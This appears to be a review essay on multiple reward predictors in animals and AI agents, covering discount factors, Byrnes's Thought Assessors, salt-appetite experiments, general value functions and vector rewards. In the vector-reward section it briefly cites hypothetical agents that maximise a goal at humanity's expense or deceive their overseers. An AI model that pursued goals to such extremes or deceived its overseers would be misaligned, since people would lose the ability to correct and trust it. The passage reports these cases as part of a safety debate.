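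Discounting in this way may be reasonable when the risk of losing a reward is unknown. A discount factor of 0.9 makes sense if a reward has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step. An animal that doesn't know the chance, and thinks every value equally likely, should average the discounts for all of them, which gives 1/(1 + t). Masset and colleagues likewise argue that non-exponential discounting can be optimal when the environment is uncertain. The drawback is that an agent may not keep to its plans. If it discounts hyperbolically, it will set out for the reward of 1.4 and then, when both rewards are close, take the reward of 1.

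### Four tasks on a track

Masset and colleagues tested the advantages in simulation. Their agent moved along a track of 15 states that began with a cue and contained one main reward. The reward's size and position were fixed within an episode but could change between episodes. In each episode the agent learned the value of the cue by ordinary temporal-difference learning, with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small neural network, the decoder, then received these values and had to report something about the reward. It trained for 2,000 episodes, and its only feedback was whether each report was right or wrong.

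For comparison, other agents used only one or two different discount factors but still had three predictors, so every decoder received the same number of inputs. The researchers also varied the learning rate and the amount of training slightly between episodes to keep decoders from memorizing the exact value that went with each reward.

In the simplest task, the decoder had to report when the reward would come, whatever its size. This is the same problem as with the two rewards worth 0.81, and using several discount factors solves it in the same way.

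In another task, agents had to report the hyperbolic value of the cue. The reward could take four sizes and eight positions, so there were 32 possible answers. An agent can calculate this value only if it knows both the reward's size and delay, and only agents with several discount factors reported it reliably.

In a third task, the agent had to work out when the reward would arrive before it had finished learning. Suppose the reward is 1, two steps away, and every predictor has reached only 30% of its final value. The predictor with γ = 0.9 is then at 0.24 instead of 0.81, and a learner with no other information might conclude that the reward was much further away. But the predictor with γ = 0.5 is at 0.075, so the ratio between the two is 0.31, the same as after learning. Masset and colleagues prove that the timing remains recoverable throughout learning if rewards are positive and always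 arrive at the same steps, and if the predictors start from similar values and learn at similar rates.

The remaining task added a small random reward at every state and let the agent travel the track only once. The decoder had to estimate the cue's value at γ = 0.9 once the noise had averaged out. A short horizon worked better when the main reward was near, because it left out most of the later noise, but only a long horizon could detect a more distant reward. An agent with several horizons could estimate how far away the reward was and rely on the appropriate one.

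One experiment tested this last advantage in a maze with two decision points. A reliable reward was close to one decision point and far from the other, rewards elsewhere were random, and the agent learned from only three journeys. Agents with a single discount factor chose correctly 77% of the time with γ = 0.6 and 83% with γ = 0.99. An agent with both discount factors chose correctly 94% of the time.

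Masset and colleagues note that the values in this model do not drive behaviour directly. They give the decoder a richer description of the situation, and the decoder learns separately for each task how to use it. The results show that several horizons preserve useful information and that a small network can learn to extract it. They are weaker evidence of how often an agent would need that information, since three of the four tasks require timing information or a different discount curve, which a single value can't supply. Choosing the right horizon also requires knowing whether the near or the distant future is more certain. On the track, the values were enough to determine this, but Masset and colleagues say that other environments may need a separate estimate of uncertainty.

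They also tried an arrangement without a decoder, closer to the Atari agents. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft, a network chose every action with γ = 0.99 while also learning values for 25 other discount factors. The researchers then checked how well each set of values ranked situations by the total reward the agent went on to receive, discounted at 0.99. Values with a shorter horizon gave the more accurate ranking close to the landing site, even though the target had a long horizon, while longer horizons did better far from the site. This test measured the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the additional horizons made the spacecraft land better. Masset and colleagues cite earlier work on other agents as evidence that additional horizons improve performance in complex environments.

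## The case for a separate predictor for each innate signal

Every predictor in the previous section forecast the same reward. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain also learns to forecast many other signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands, such as a salty taste, a flinch, goosebumps or tears. Circuits specified by genes produce these signals. Byrnes presents this as his own belief, not the consensus of neuroscientists. He hopes to learn how people could control the motives of future AI systems that work like brains.

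### Thought Assessors and the scorecard

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts life with almost no useful content and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of mostly fixed circuits for functions such as hunger, pain and reflexes. It also does its own sensory processing. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, can detect faces and threats without training.

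A person can shudder at the word "spider", but genes cannot specify which cells in the cortex will come to represent spiders. An innate circuit therefore has no direct way to respond to the word. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, solve this problem. Each one receives the cortex's current activity, which he calls a thought, and predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem.

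Suppose one Thought Assessor predicts flinching and learns by the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.5. A spider in the kitchen makes someone flinch. The prediction was 0 and the signal was 1, so the connection weights from "spider" and "kitchen" both rise to 0.5. The next day the kitchen is empty and the person doesn't flinch, so "kitchen" falls to 0.25. Then a spider in the garden makes them flinch again, which raises "spider" to 0.75 and "garden" to 0.25. After more days like these, nearly all the prediction will come from "spider". A conversation about spiders activates some of the same cells in the cortex, so it will also raise the prediction.

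In Byrnes's account, a decision goes like this:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat that cake".
2. Each Thought Assessor predicts its own signal: sweetness, salivation, nausea and so on.
3. The predictions together form what Byrnes calls a scorecard. Each entry always stands for the same signal, whatever the person has learned, so innate circuits can use it.
4. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about the body. It then issues an overall verdict, which Byrnes calls valence, and bodily reactions such as a faster heartbeat.
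5. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
6. The signals that the Steering Subsystem actually produces then correct the Thought Assessors.

One of the Thought Assessors predicts valence, so it works much like a value function. The Steering Subsystem can use this prediction or replace it. When it uses the prediction, that prediction becomes the target for the one made a moment earlier, so predictions spread backwards in time. The new prediction V(s′) plays the same role in temporal-difference learning.

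In Byrnes's model, the brain still relies heavily on one number, valence. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he guesses that the valence predictor takes up about a fifth of the striatum and related areas in rodents, while each of the others takes up a tiny fraction of 1%. He also proposes that the other predictors mostly look only a few seconds ahead. Someone whose crush wants them to get a job before they date may feel motivated by the thought of the date while checking the spelling in an application, but they don't blush. In 2026 Byrnes added that the limit of a few seconds was too simple, at least for humans, who can feel sick at the idea of a food that once disgusted them. But if he is broadly right, an animal making a long plan works much like a learner with a single value function, and the many predictors matter mostly when the outcome is near.

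### Why evolution might favour many training signals

Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, made an evolutionary case for Byrnes's view in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the structure of networks and the rules for adjusting them, but have neglected the signals that networks learn from. He also thinks evolution put much of its complexity into those signals.

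An animal can't learn how to live from its success at reproducing, because the result comes too late. Marblestone argues that evolution therefore built many earlier rewards, for things like warmth, play and exploration. Squirrels and humans have cortexes with a similar structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because different innate signals direct their learning.

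This would also help explain how a small genome can produce a capable brain. Marblestone told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that a larger cortex needs few new genes, since it mostly repeats the same structure. An innate response to spiders, by contrast, needs its own wiring instructions, and probably its own cell types, so that the right neurons connect without learning. The genes don't have to encode a response to every situation involving a spider, because the learned predictors extend the innate response to new ones.

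Marblestone's evidence includes a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues. They found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone would expect this, but it is weak evidence for his conclusion, because an animal also needs specialized cells for reflexes and navigation, and a count of cell types doesn't show how many of them train anything.

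Fruit flies offer more direct support. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations. One compartment can learn which smells predict food while another learns which predict harm. This is close to a set of Thought Assessors, but with about 20 signals instead of hundreds. Flies are also distant relatives of mammals, and their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago.

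Marblestone also describes young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the song of an older bird. The response weakens when the bird sings to a potential mate. This shows that an animal can reward itself for matching a memory and that the reward can depend on the situation, but not that the bird has many such signals. Marblestone says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and he told Patel it was very speculative. He thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and many years.

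### Thirst at the two ports

Reward Bases, the model by Millidge and colleagues from the first section, puts a similar idea into equations, though for a few basic needs and not for every innate signal. It weights each separate value by the animal's current need:

V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

With equal weights, the mouse with two ports goes right. If thirst triples the weight on water, the totals become

left: 3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.9

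right: 3 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.3

and the mouse goes left at once. The choice changes when the weight on water passes 1.8.

A mouse that had stored only the totals would keep going right. The water there would now be worth more to it, so its value for the right port would climb from 0.7 towards 1.3, while its value for the left port stayed at 0.3. Unless it sometimes tried the left port, it would never learn that the left port had become better.

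The model needs a source for the weights. Millidge and colleagues suggest that each weight could be proportional to the gap between the best level of something in the body and its current level. The weight for salt would then be positive in an animal that lacks salt and negative in one that has too much. The hypothalamus might compute this gap without learning.

A defender of the scalar reward could treat thirst as part of the mouse's situation, so that a single value function stores one value for "left port, thirsty" and another for "left port, not thirsty". Millidge and colleagues object that such a learner would have to discover from experience how thirst changes the value of everything, and again for each degree of thirst. It would also have no reliable way to act correctly in a bodily state it had never been in.

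Reward Bases has a similar weakness if animals learn only about what they currently need. This seems to happen in some experiments that Millidge and colleagues cite. For instance, fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than fish that first encountered it when full. To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues let need scale the prediction errors too, which makes the learning rate for each reward proportional to mᵢ². An animal with half the usual need for water would then learn about it at a quarter of the usual speed, and one with no need for water would learn nothing about it. A mouse that found a spring when it had no need for water could not head there later when it was thirsty.

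### Rats that had never needed salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when a need is completely new. They repeatedly inserted a metal lever into a rat's cage, along with a sound, and then squirted water about three times as salty as seawater into its mouth through an implanted tube. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

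After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they inserted the salt lever again without giving any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing did nothing. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change.

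Over 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws while the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good. They didn't taste the salt water again until later that day, and most of their reactions to it were now positive. After several days with free access to salt, their attraction to the lever partly reversed, again before they had retasted the concentrated solution.

If the rats had stored a single value for the lever, say −1, it should still have been −1 after the injections. With Reward Bases, they would have stored a salt prediction of 1. When their need for salt changed its weight from −1 to +1, the lever's value would also have changed from −1 to +1. The rats could learn the prediction even while they disliked salt, since the square of a negative weight is positive.

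Millidge and colleagues simulated the experiment and obtained the same reversal, but they had to assume that rats have a built-in category for salt. The simulation shows that the model can explain the result, not that rats use it. Byrnes's explanation is much the same. In his account, the Thought Assessors make the same prediction of salt before and after the injections, and the valence predictor still predicts a bad outcome. The Steering Subsystem overrides the valence prediction because it responds differently to expected salt when the body lacks it.

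### Did the rats plan instead?

A rat could also have worked out the lever's value on the spot. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish two ways to evaluate a cue. A model-free learner stores values from past experience, while a model-based learner remembers what leads to what and works out the value when it needs it. They think the rats used the model-based method. A rat that remembers that the lever leads to intense saltiness can judge that saltiness by its current needs, without a separate store of expected salt.

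They acknowledge a gap in this explanation. A planner needs a value for each possible outcome of a cue, and memory usually supplies it. These rats had only unpleasant memories of intense saltiness. By planning, they could predict that salt was coming, but something else had to make it desirable. Both explanations therefore need a representation of salt in particular and an innate link between salt and the body's need for it.

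The explanations differ in what else the rat would know. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with salt. A learner with Reward Bases knows how much salt to expect when it enters the corridor, but not that the room comes next. If someone carries it straight to the room and shows it that the salt is gone, its prediction at the corridor will not change until it walks from the corridor to the room again. A planner knows that the corridor leads to the room, so it will immediately stop expecting salt when it enters the corridor.

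*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* recounts a 1960 experiment by Gonzalez and Diamond in which rats walked down an alley to an empty box. The researchers later put them directly into the same box when it was full of food. The next time the rats were in the alley, they ran. This is good evidence that rats can plan, though it doesn't show that they did so with the salt lever.

Millidge and colleagues argue that need can change behaviour without planning, though they don't deny that mammals plan. Researchers generally think planning depends on the cortex, but fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. Instead of planning, an animal could store how often it expects to visit each future situation, which is the idea behind successor features in AI. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of reward, this method needed 1,296 stored numbers,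 whereas Reward Bases needed 108 and performed about as well.

In another model, the brain keeps a cue's learned value, and the body's current state transforms it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) uses this to explain how the value of a salt cue can change from negative to positive. But the transformation has to be selective, because the rats' interest in the sugar lever did not increase. The brain would still need to know which cue signaled salt.

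Byrnes also points out a simpler possibility. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food, so they might have learned that salt is good when they need it and applied this to a much stronger taste. A single value function that took the body's state as an input could do that. Byrnes doesn't favour this explanation, but he says it is worth checking. If it is right, the salt experiment gives little support to separate predictors.

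### When thirst does not change the choice

Some rats fail to make an adjustment that looks no harder. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

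This is a problem for the simplest version of Reward Bases. If the rats had learned to predict water from the lever, thirst should have raised the lever's value immediately.

Byrnes suggests that timing mainly explains the difference. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds, and the salt arrived just as the lever withdrew. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. If specific predictions fade within seconds, as they would with a low discount factor, the prediction of water might never have become attached to the lever.

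Balleine found some support for this in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Their lack of hunger seemed to affect only the last step. The smell of food at the flap could also explain this result, but Byrnes reports that a later study tested the delay more systematically and confirmed its effect.

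A salt experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) suggests that a need can make rats more active without directing them to a particular action. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt-water door opened by itself. Making the rats crave salt affected how much they pressed the lever, but both groups pressed equally often, although pressing had brought salt to only one of them. Byrnes thinks the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which gave them a general urge to act, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

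Millidge and colleagues note that each type of reward could have its own discount factor, so predictions of water could fade faster than predictions of other rewards.

### What the recordings add

If the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type than to another. Millidge and colleagues looked for such neurons among 19 dopamine neurons that Armin Lak and others had recorded in one monkey. Each picture the monkey saw predicted one of three amounts of juice or one of two amounts of banana. Lak's team had used the recordings as evidence for the position Schultz defends, that dopamine neurons signal subjective value whatever the type of reward.

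The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amount of juice and the larger piece of banana. Across neurons, responses to the pictures for these two rewards were almost uncorrelated, with a slightly negative coefficient. If all the neurons sent the same signal, those that responded strongly to one picture should also have responded strongly to the other. For 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended significantly on the type of reward. None of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data produced as many as seven.

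One neuron responded more to larger amounts of juice, but its firing fell below its resting rate when the picture predicted the larger piece of banana. This drop would be expected in a neuron that signals only fluid, because the banana contains less fluid than the average reward in the experiment. An optimistic predictor, described in the previous section, might also respond this way to the second-best reward. But it should then respond even less to the small piece of banana, and this neuron responded almost equally to both pieces. However, its firing rate could not fall much further, so the comparison is not decisive.

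All 19 neurons still responded more to rewards that the monkey valued more, and most responded to both food and fluid, in different proportions. This rules out separate groups of neurons for food and fluid. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can learn the correct separate values even when its dopamine neurons carry random mixtures of the prediction errors. They call the analysis of the neurons preliminary, as it must be with only 19 neurons from one monkey.

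Millidge and colleagues also modelled an experiment on rats that had learned to press one lever for food and another for sugar. The experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one reward, then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The lever for that reward produced a smaller dopamine response on the first trial, before the rats had received the reward from the lever again. A single stored value could not have changed so quickly. Reward Bases reproduces the drop, although Millidge and colleagues chose its weights to fit the data, and a planner might produce it too.

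Dopamine may not link salt to the body's need for it, however. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that the response of midbrain dopamine neurons to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance, as Reward Bases would predict. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt. The study measured appetite for salt itself, not attraction to a cue, so this result doesn't contradict Robinson and Berridge. It counts against the proposal by Millidge and colleagues that dopamine carries the weights to the striatum, at least for salt. It is less of a problem for Byrnes's version, which places the link between salt and need in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

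## The case for vector rewards and general predictions in artificial agents

In Byrnes's model, genes determine which signals the brain learns to predict. An engineer can have an artificial agent predict any signal it can measure, even one unrelated to how well things are going, such as the temperature of a motor. Some researchers have an agent make thousands of predictions but keep a single reward. Others want to split the reward into several numbers.

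### Three choices define a prediction

A general value function applies the mathematics of ordinary value functions to any signal, and *Gamma-Nets* (2019) lists the three choices that define one:

- Signal: the quantity that the prediction adds up over time. Researchers call it the cumulant.
- Horizon: how far ahead the sum reaches, which the discount factor γ usually sets.
- Way of behaving: the policy that the prediction assumes.

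*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes a small wheeled robot that made such predictions. The robot followed the walls of a two-metre pen and updated its predictions every 0.1 seconds. One of its sensors measured motor current on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot's predictions of this current used the sensor reading as the signal, wall-following as the way of behaving, and horizons that included γ = 0.95.

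With γ = 0.95, the next reading has a weight of 1, the one after it 0.95, the next 0.9025 and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the prediction covers roughly 20 steps, or two seconds. If the current stays at 0.3, the correct prediction is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If rougher floor one second ahead will raise the current to 0.8, the ten readings before the change contribute 2.4 and all the later ones 9.6. The correct prediction is then 12, so it doubles one second before the current changes.

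The robot learns this prediction with the temporal-difference rule, using the current in place of the reward. On the smooth floor, the error is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 − 6 = 0, so the prediction does not change.

Modayil and colleagues' robot predicted 53 sensor readings and 487 features computed from its sensors, each at four horizons from 0.1 to 8 seconds, for a total of 2,160 predictions. An ordinary laptop updated all of them in 55 milliseconds, and most of the learning was complete within half an hour. The predictions for a light sensor rose before the robot reached a lamp and fell before it had passed. They became temporarily inaccurate when the robot stopped next to the lamp to cool its motors.

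### What Horde's robots learned in parallel

All 2,160 predictions were about the policy the robot was actually following. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) had dropped this restriction earlier the same year in *Horde*. Horde is a large set of small independent learners, called demons, each with its own general value function. All of them learn from the same stream of experience.

A demon can therefore predict what would happen under a policy that the robot seldom follows, such as driving forward until it meets an obstacle. For this prediction, the signal is 1 at every step, and γ stays at 1 until the front sensor detects something close, then drops to 0. The prediction is then the number of steps left before the obstacle. Sutton and colleagues also let a demon add a final amount when its prediction ends, so they count four choices instead of three.

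Learning about many policies at once is difficult because the robot can do only one thing at a time. Each of Horde's demons learns from short stretches in which the robot happens to act as that demon's policy would. When the robot does something the policy would never do, the algorithm stops using later errors to correct predictions made before that action. Learning about one policy while following another is called off-policy learning, and reliable methods for doing it with large numbers of features were then only a few years old.

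Sutton and colleagues tested demons on the same robot:

- One demon learned to predict the time until the robot hit an obstacle.
- Another predicted how long the robot's wheels would take to stop. When the researchers moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor, the demon adjusted its predictions.
- Eight demons each learned how to maximize a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random. They needed 100,000 steps. A single demon that controlled the robot needed about 25,000, so training eight in turn would have taken about twice as long.
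- One demon learned from eight and a half hours of random driving how to reach a light. When the researchers gave it control, the robot usually turned and drove straight there.

These experiments show that demons can learn useful things from behaviour unrelated to their goals, but they involved at most eight demons at a time. Sutton and colleagues had run thousands on a laptop, but *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) points out that no experiment had measured how well Horde learned at that scale. Sutton and colleagues also admit that they made "only suggestive comments" about how a robot could use this knowledge.

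### Engines, water plants and OaK

Most recent applications use general value functions to make forecasts that people or other programs can act on. In *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), an agent predicted sensor readings in a water treatment plant and kept learning while the plant ran. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a similar network that predicted the reading a fixed number of steps ahead.

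Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, forecast when a machine will fail and how. To predict its remaining life, they add 1 for every step until failure. To estimate the probability of a particular kind of failure, they add 1 only if the machine fails in that way. Their method can also learn from incomplete records. A record that covers an engine's steps 50 to 60 and then ends doesn't show when the engine failed, so it lacks the answer that ordinary training needs. But temporal-difference learning can use the fact that the remaining life at step 50 should be one step longer than at step 51. On simulated machines and a NASA benchmark, the method beat the same network with ordinary training, especially when few records ran to failure.

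An agent can also learn extra predictions to improve its representation of the world, as with the dogs and birds in the distributional experiment. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes agents that find suitable general value functions on their own.

Sutton's own proposal, OaK, gives the predictions a larger role. The name stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave at that conference, lists five steps that the agent should repeat throughout its life:

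1. Construct a new feature of its situation, such as "the toy is making a sound".
2. Set itself the task of bringing that feature about.
3. Learn an option that does so.
4. Learn a model of the option, which predicts what will happen if the agent follows it.
5. Plan with the model.

The model in step 4 can consist of general value functions. The agent in OaK therefore chooses most of its own signals and uses the predictions to decide what to do.

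Researchers have tried this only on a small scale. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrated the last four steps one after another in small simulated worlds, and left running them together for later work. Sutton said in a lecture at MIT in May 2026 that he could not yet show large-scale examples, mainly for lack of networks that can keep learning reliably without forgetting what they know or losing the ability to learn (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). He has since started a company, Oak Lab, which hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, according to Nichols (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

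### Successor features

There is a simpler way to turn predictions into choices when the reward is a weighted sum of the signals. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on parcels delivered, battery used and noise made. For each route, it learns one general value function per signal, all with the same policy and discount factor. These predictions are its successor features, ψ. If w is the list of weights, the value Q of taking a route is

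Q = ψ·w

which means multiplying each prediction by its weight and adding the results. By day, a parcel is worth 5, a unit of battery −1 and a unit of noise −0.25. At night, noise counts −1.

| | Parcels | Battery | Noise | Q by day | Q at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Lift | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The robot takes the corridor by day and the lift at night. It doesn't have to relearn anything in the evening, because only the weights w have changed. If nobody gives it the new weights, it can estimate them from a few rewards.

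André Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features in 2017, extending an idea Peter Dayan published in 1993. The formula is the same as the one for need-weighted values in the Reward Bases model, with ψ in place of the separate values and w in place of the needs. The main difference is that a designer can choose any features and weights, while in an animal, evolution would have fixed the types of reward and the body would set the weights.

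This also explains the gap in storage between the two methods in the simulated room with 36 squares. The version that needed 1,296 numbers used "being in this square" as its features, so it stored 36 predictions for each square. Reward Bases stored three for each square, one per type of reward. The extra predictions are useful if a new kind of reward appears in one of the squares, because the agent can give that square a weight at once, whereas Reward Bases would have to learn a new set of values.

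Both methods are limited because each prediction assumes a particular policy. Suppose a hungry mouse has learned to go through a door to a junction and turn right for food. To the left of the junction is a spring worth 0.9 to a mouse at the door, and next to the door is a puddle worth 0.3. When the mouse becomes thirsty, its prediction for the door still assumes that it will turn right, so it expects no water through the door and drinks from the puddle.

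Barreto and colleagues solve this by storing successor features for several policies and giving each action the highest value predicted under any of them. If one stored policy turns left at the junction, the door scores 0.9 and the mouse finds the spring. They proved that if the predictions are accurate, an agent that picks the highest-valued action does at least as well as it would by following any one of the stored policies.

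### Why Vamplew and colleagues want vector rewards

The delivery robot keeps its predictions separate, but it still maximizes one weighted sum. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should receive a vector reward and should not have to choose between its parts by a fixed weighted sum. Responding to "Reward is enough", they agree that a scalar reward is sufficient for an agent to acquire knowledge and learn by imitation. They argue that it is not sufficient for the full range of social intelligence and language, where an agent might want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

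Vamplew and colleagues argue that a scalar reward is the special case, whereas Silver and colleagues had described methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. A scalar reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, but a method for one reward can't necessarily handle several.

Their main technical objection is to the weighted sum. Suppose a self-driving car has four possible plans, which designers have scored from 0 to 10:

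| Plan | Speed | Safety | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The moderate plan dominates the roundabout plan, so nobody who cares about speed and safety should choose the roundabout one. No plan dominates any of the other three, so they are Pareto optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

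Most passengers would probably choose the moderate plan, but it never has the highest weighted sum. If speed has a weight of w and safety 1 − w, the fast plan scores 10w, the slow plan 10 × (1 − w) and the moderate plan always 4. For any w, either the fast or the slow plan scores at least 5. This happens whenever the front bends inwards, as it does here.

Keeping the scores separate also allows the trade-off to change after training. A vector learner can learn a policy for each point on the front while following only one. If the city then decides that safety matters more, someone can select a different policy without retraining the car.

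Vamplew and colleagues also think this matters for safety more broadly. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, and suggested that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They would rather have designers list several goals and let people review what the agent did and adjust the trade-offs. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, the system could recognize that it doesn't know the right trade-off and shut down or ask someone. Afterwards, it could report which goals it had traded against each other, whereas a scalar agent could only report that its action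 had the highest expected reward.

### How a defender of the scalar reward can reply

The car example is an argument only against fixed weighted sums. A reward that depends on the history of the trip could equal the lower of the two scores, which would give the moderate plan 4, the roundabout plan 3 and the others 0.

Defenders can also question how much the missing plan matters. A car that alternated between the fast and slow plans would average 5 on both scores, which beats the moderate plan if only long-run averages count. But the average doesn't help a passenger on one of the fast trips. Also, a weighted sum with equal weights gives alternating evenly the same score as always driving fast.

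Vamplew and colleagues give an example of a goal that no scalar can represent, a strict priority in which any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. This breaks the continuity condition from the reward hypothesis. In practice, putting a large weight on safety often has the same effect. If the car's scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on safety and 1 on speed is enough, because one point of safety is then worth more than the whole speed scale. Few people hold such a priority strictly, since anyone who did would rarely travel by car.

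To train an agent for many different priorities, designers would have to score speed and safety separately, so they would need a vector reward. This is true even if a defender of scalar reward treats changing priorities as part of the agent's situation, as with the mouse's thirst.

Vector rewards include scalar rewards as a special case, but Silver and colleagues meant something else by generality. They think that an agent with one reward, in a rich enough world, will develop whatever internal goals it needs. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did something similar when it produced animals with separate drives, but reply that an artificial agent would have to modify its own structure to do this, and that building in several rewards is more practical. In OaK, Sutton tries to make the single-reward approach work by having the agent set itself many smaller tasks in pursuit of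 that reward.

Some of Vamplew and colleagues' biological evidence is weaker than they suggest. They argue that pain and hunger can't be part of one reward signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for days. But a scalar reward could fall sharply for pain and slowly for hunger. They have a better point about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that seems to put different rewards on a common scale. The value it assigns to food rises when the animal is hungry, so the relative weights of rewards on any common scale change with the animal's needs.

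The safety argument rests on examples, not on an experiment comparing the two kinds of agent. Separate scores would make it easier to see that the pebble collector was trading people's welfare for pebbles, but only if its designers had made people's welfare one of the scores. A vector reward also doesn't stop an agent from pursuing its goals to extremes. Vamplew and colleagues mention a different remedy for that, having the agent aim for a good enough result instead of the maximum. They also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, whatever form its reward took.

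### General predictions compared with rewards and innate signals

| | General value function | Predictor of an innate signal | Value function for one part of a vector reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the signal? | The designer, or the agent itself in OaK | Genes | The designer |
| Is more of the signal good or bad? | Neither, unless something else makes it so | Innate circuits decide, depending on the body's state | The reward and the agent's trade-offs determine this |
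| How does it affect behaviour? | Only if another part of the agent uses it | Through the verdict that innate circuits reach | Through the rule that combines the rewards |

Animals also seem to learn to predict neutral events. Modayil and colleagues cite experiments on sensory preconditioning, in which an animal repeatedly experiences one neutral stimulus followed by another, such as a light followed by a tone. At this stage the animal shows no sign of having learned anything. If the tone later comes with a shock, the animal also reacts to the light, which has never come with a shock. Before the shocks began, it must have learned that the light predicts the tone. Byrnes's Thought Assessors would not have learned this, because each one predicts a signal from the innate circuits. In his model, this learning would have to happen elsewhere, probably in the cortex.

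Horde's robot could make a general prediction of this kind without acting on it. One demon might predict that the robot will hit a wall in one second and another that it needs two seconds to stop, and the robot could still drive into the wall without braking. Sutton and colleagues suggest using such predictions to modify a policy, for example by braking when the time to stop approaches the time to impact. Someone has to write that rule, or the robot has to learn it from a reward that penalizes collisions.

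## Do dopamine neurons hold different predictions of the same reward?

Researchers have to infer a dopamine neuron's prediction from its firing, whereas an engineer can print out the prediction of every demon in a robot. If the neuron signals the difference between a reward and the predicted reward, a reward that leaves its firing unchanged must equal the prediction. Researchers call that reward the neuron's reversal point. In the standard theory, all the neurons share one prediction, so they should have the same reversal point.

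### Forty neurons and seven amounts of water

Dabney and colleagues looked for reversal points in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had already made in mice. The ventral tegmental area contains several kinds of cell, so the laboratory had used a virus to make only the dopamine neurons sensitive to light. It counted a cell as a dopamine neuron if it fired in response to pulses of blue light.

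In one experiment, mice received 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres of water at random. On half of the trials, an odour presented 1.5 seconds before the water signalled that it was coming, but not how much. The analysis covers 40 neurons, from five mice according to one passage of the paper and six according to others.

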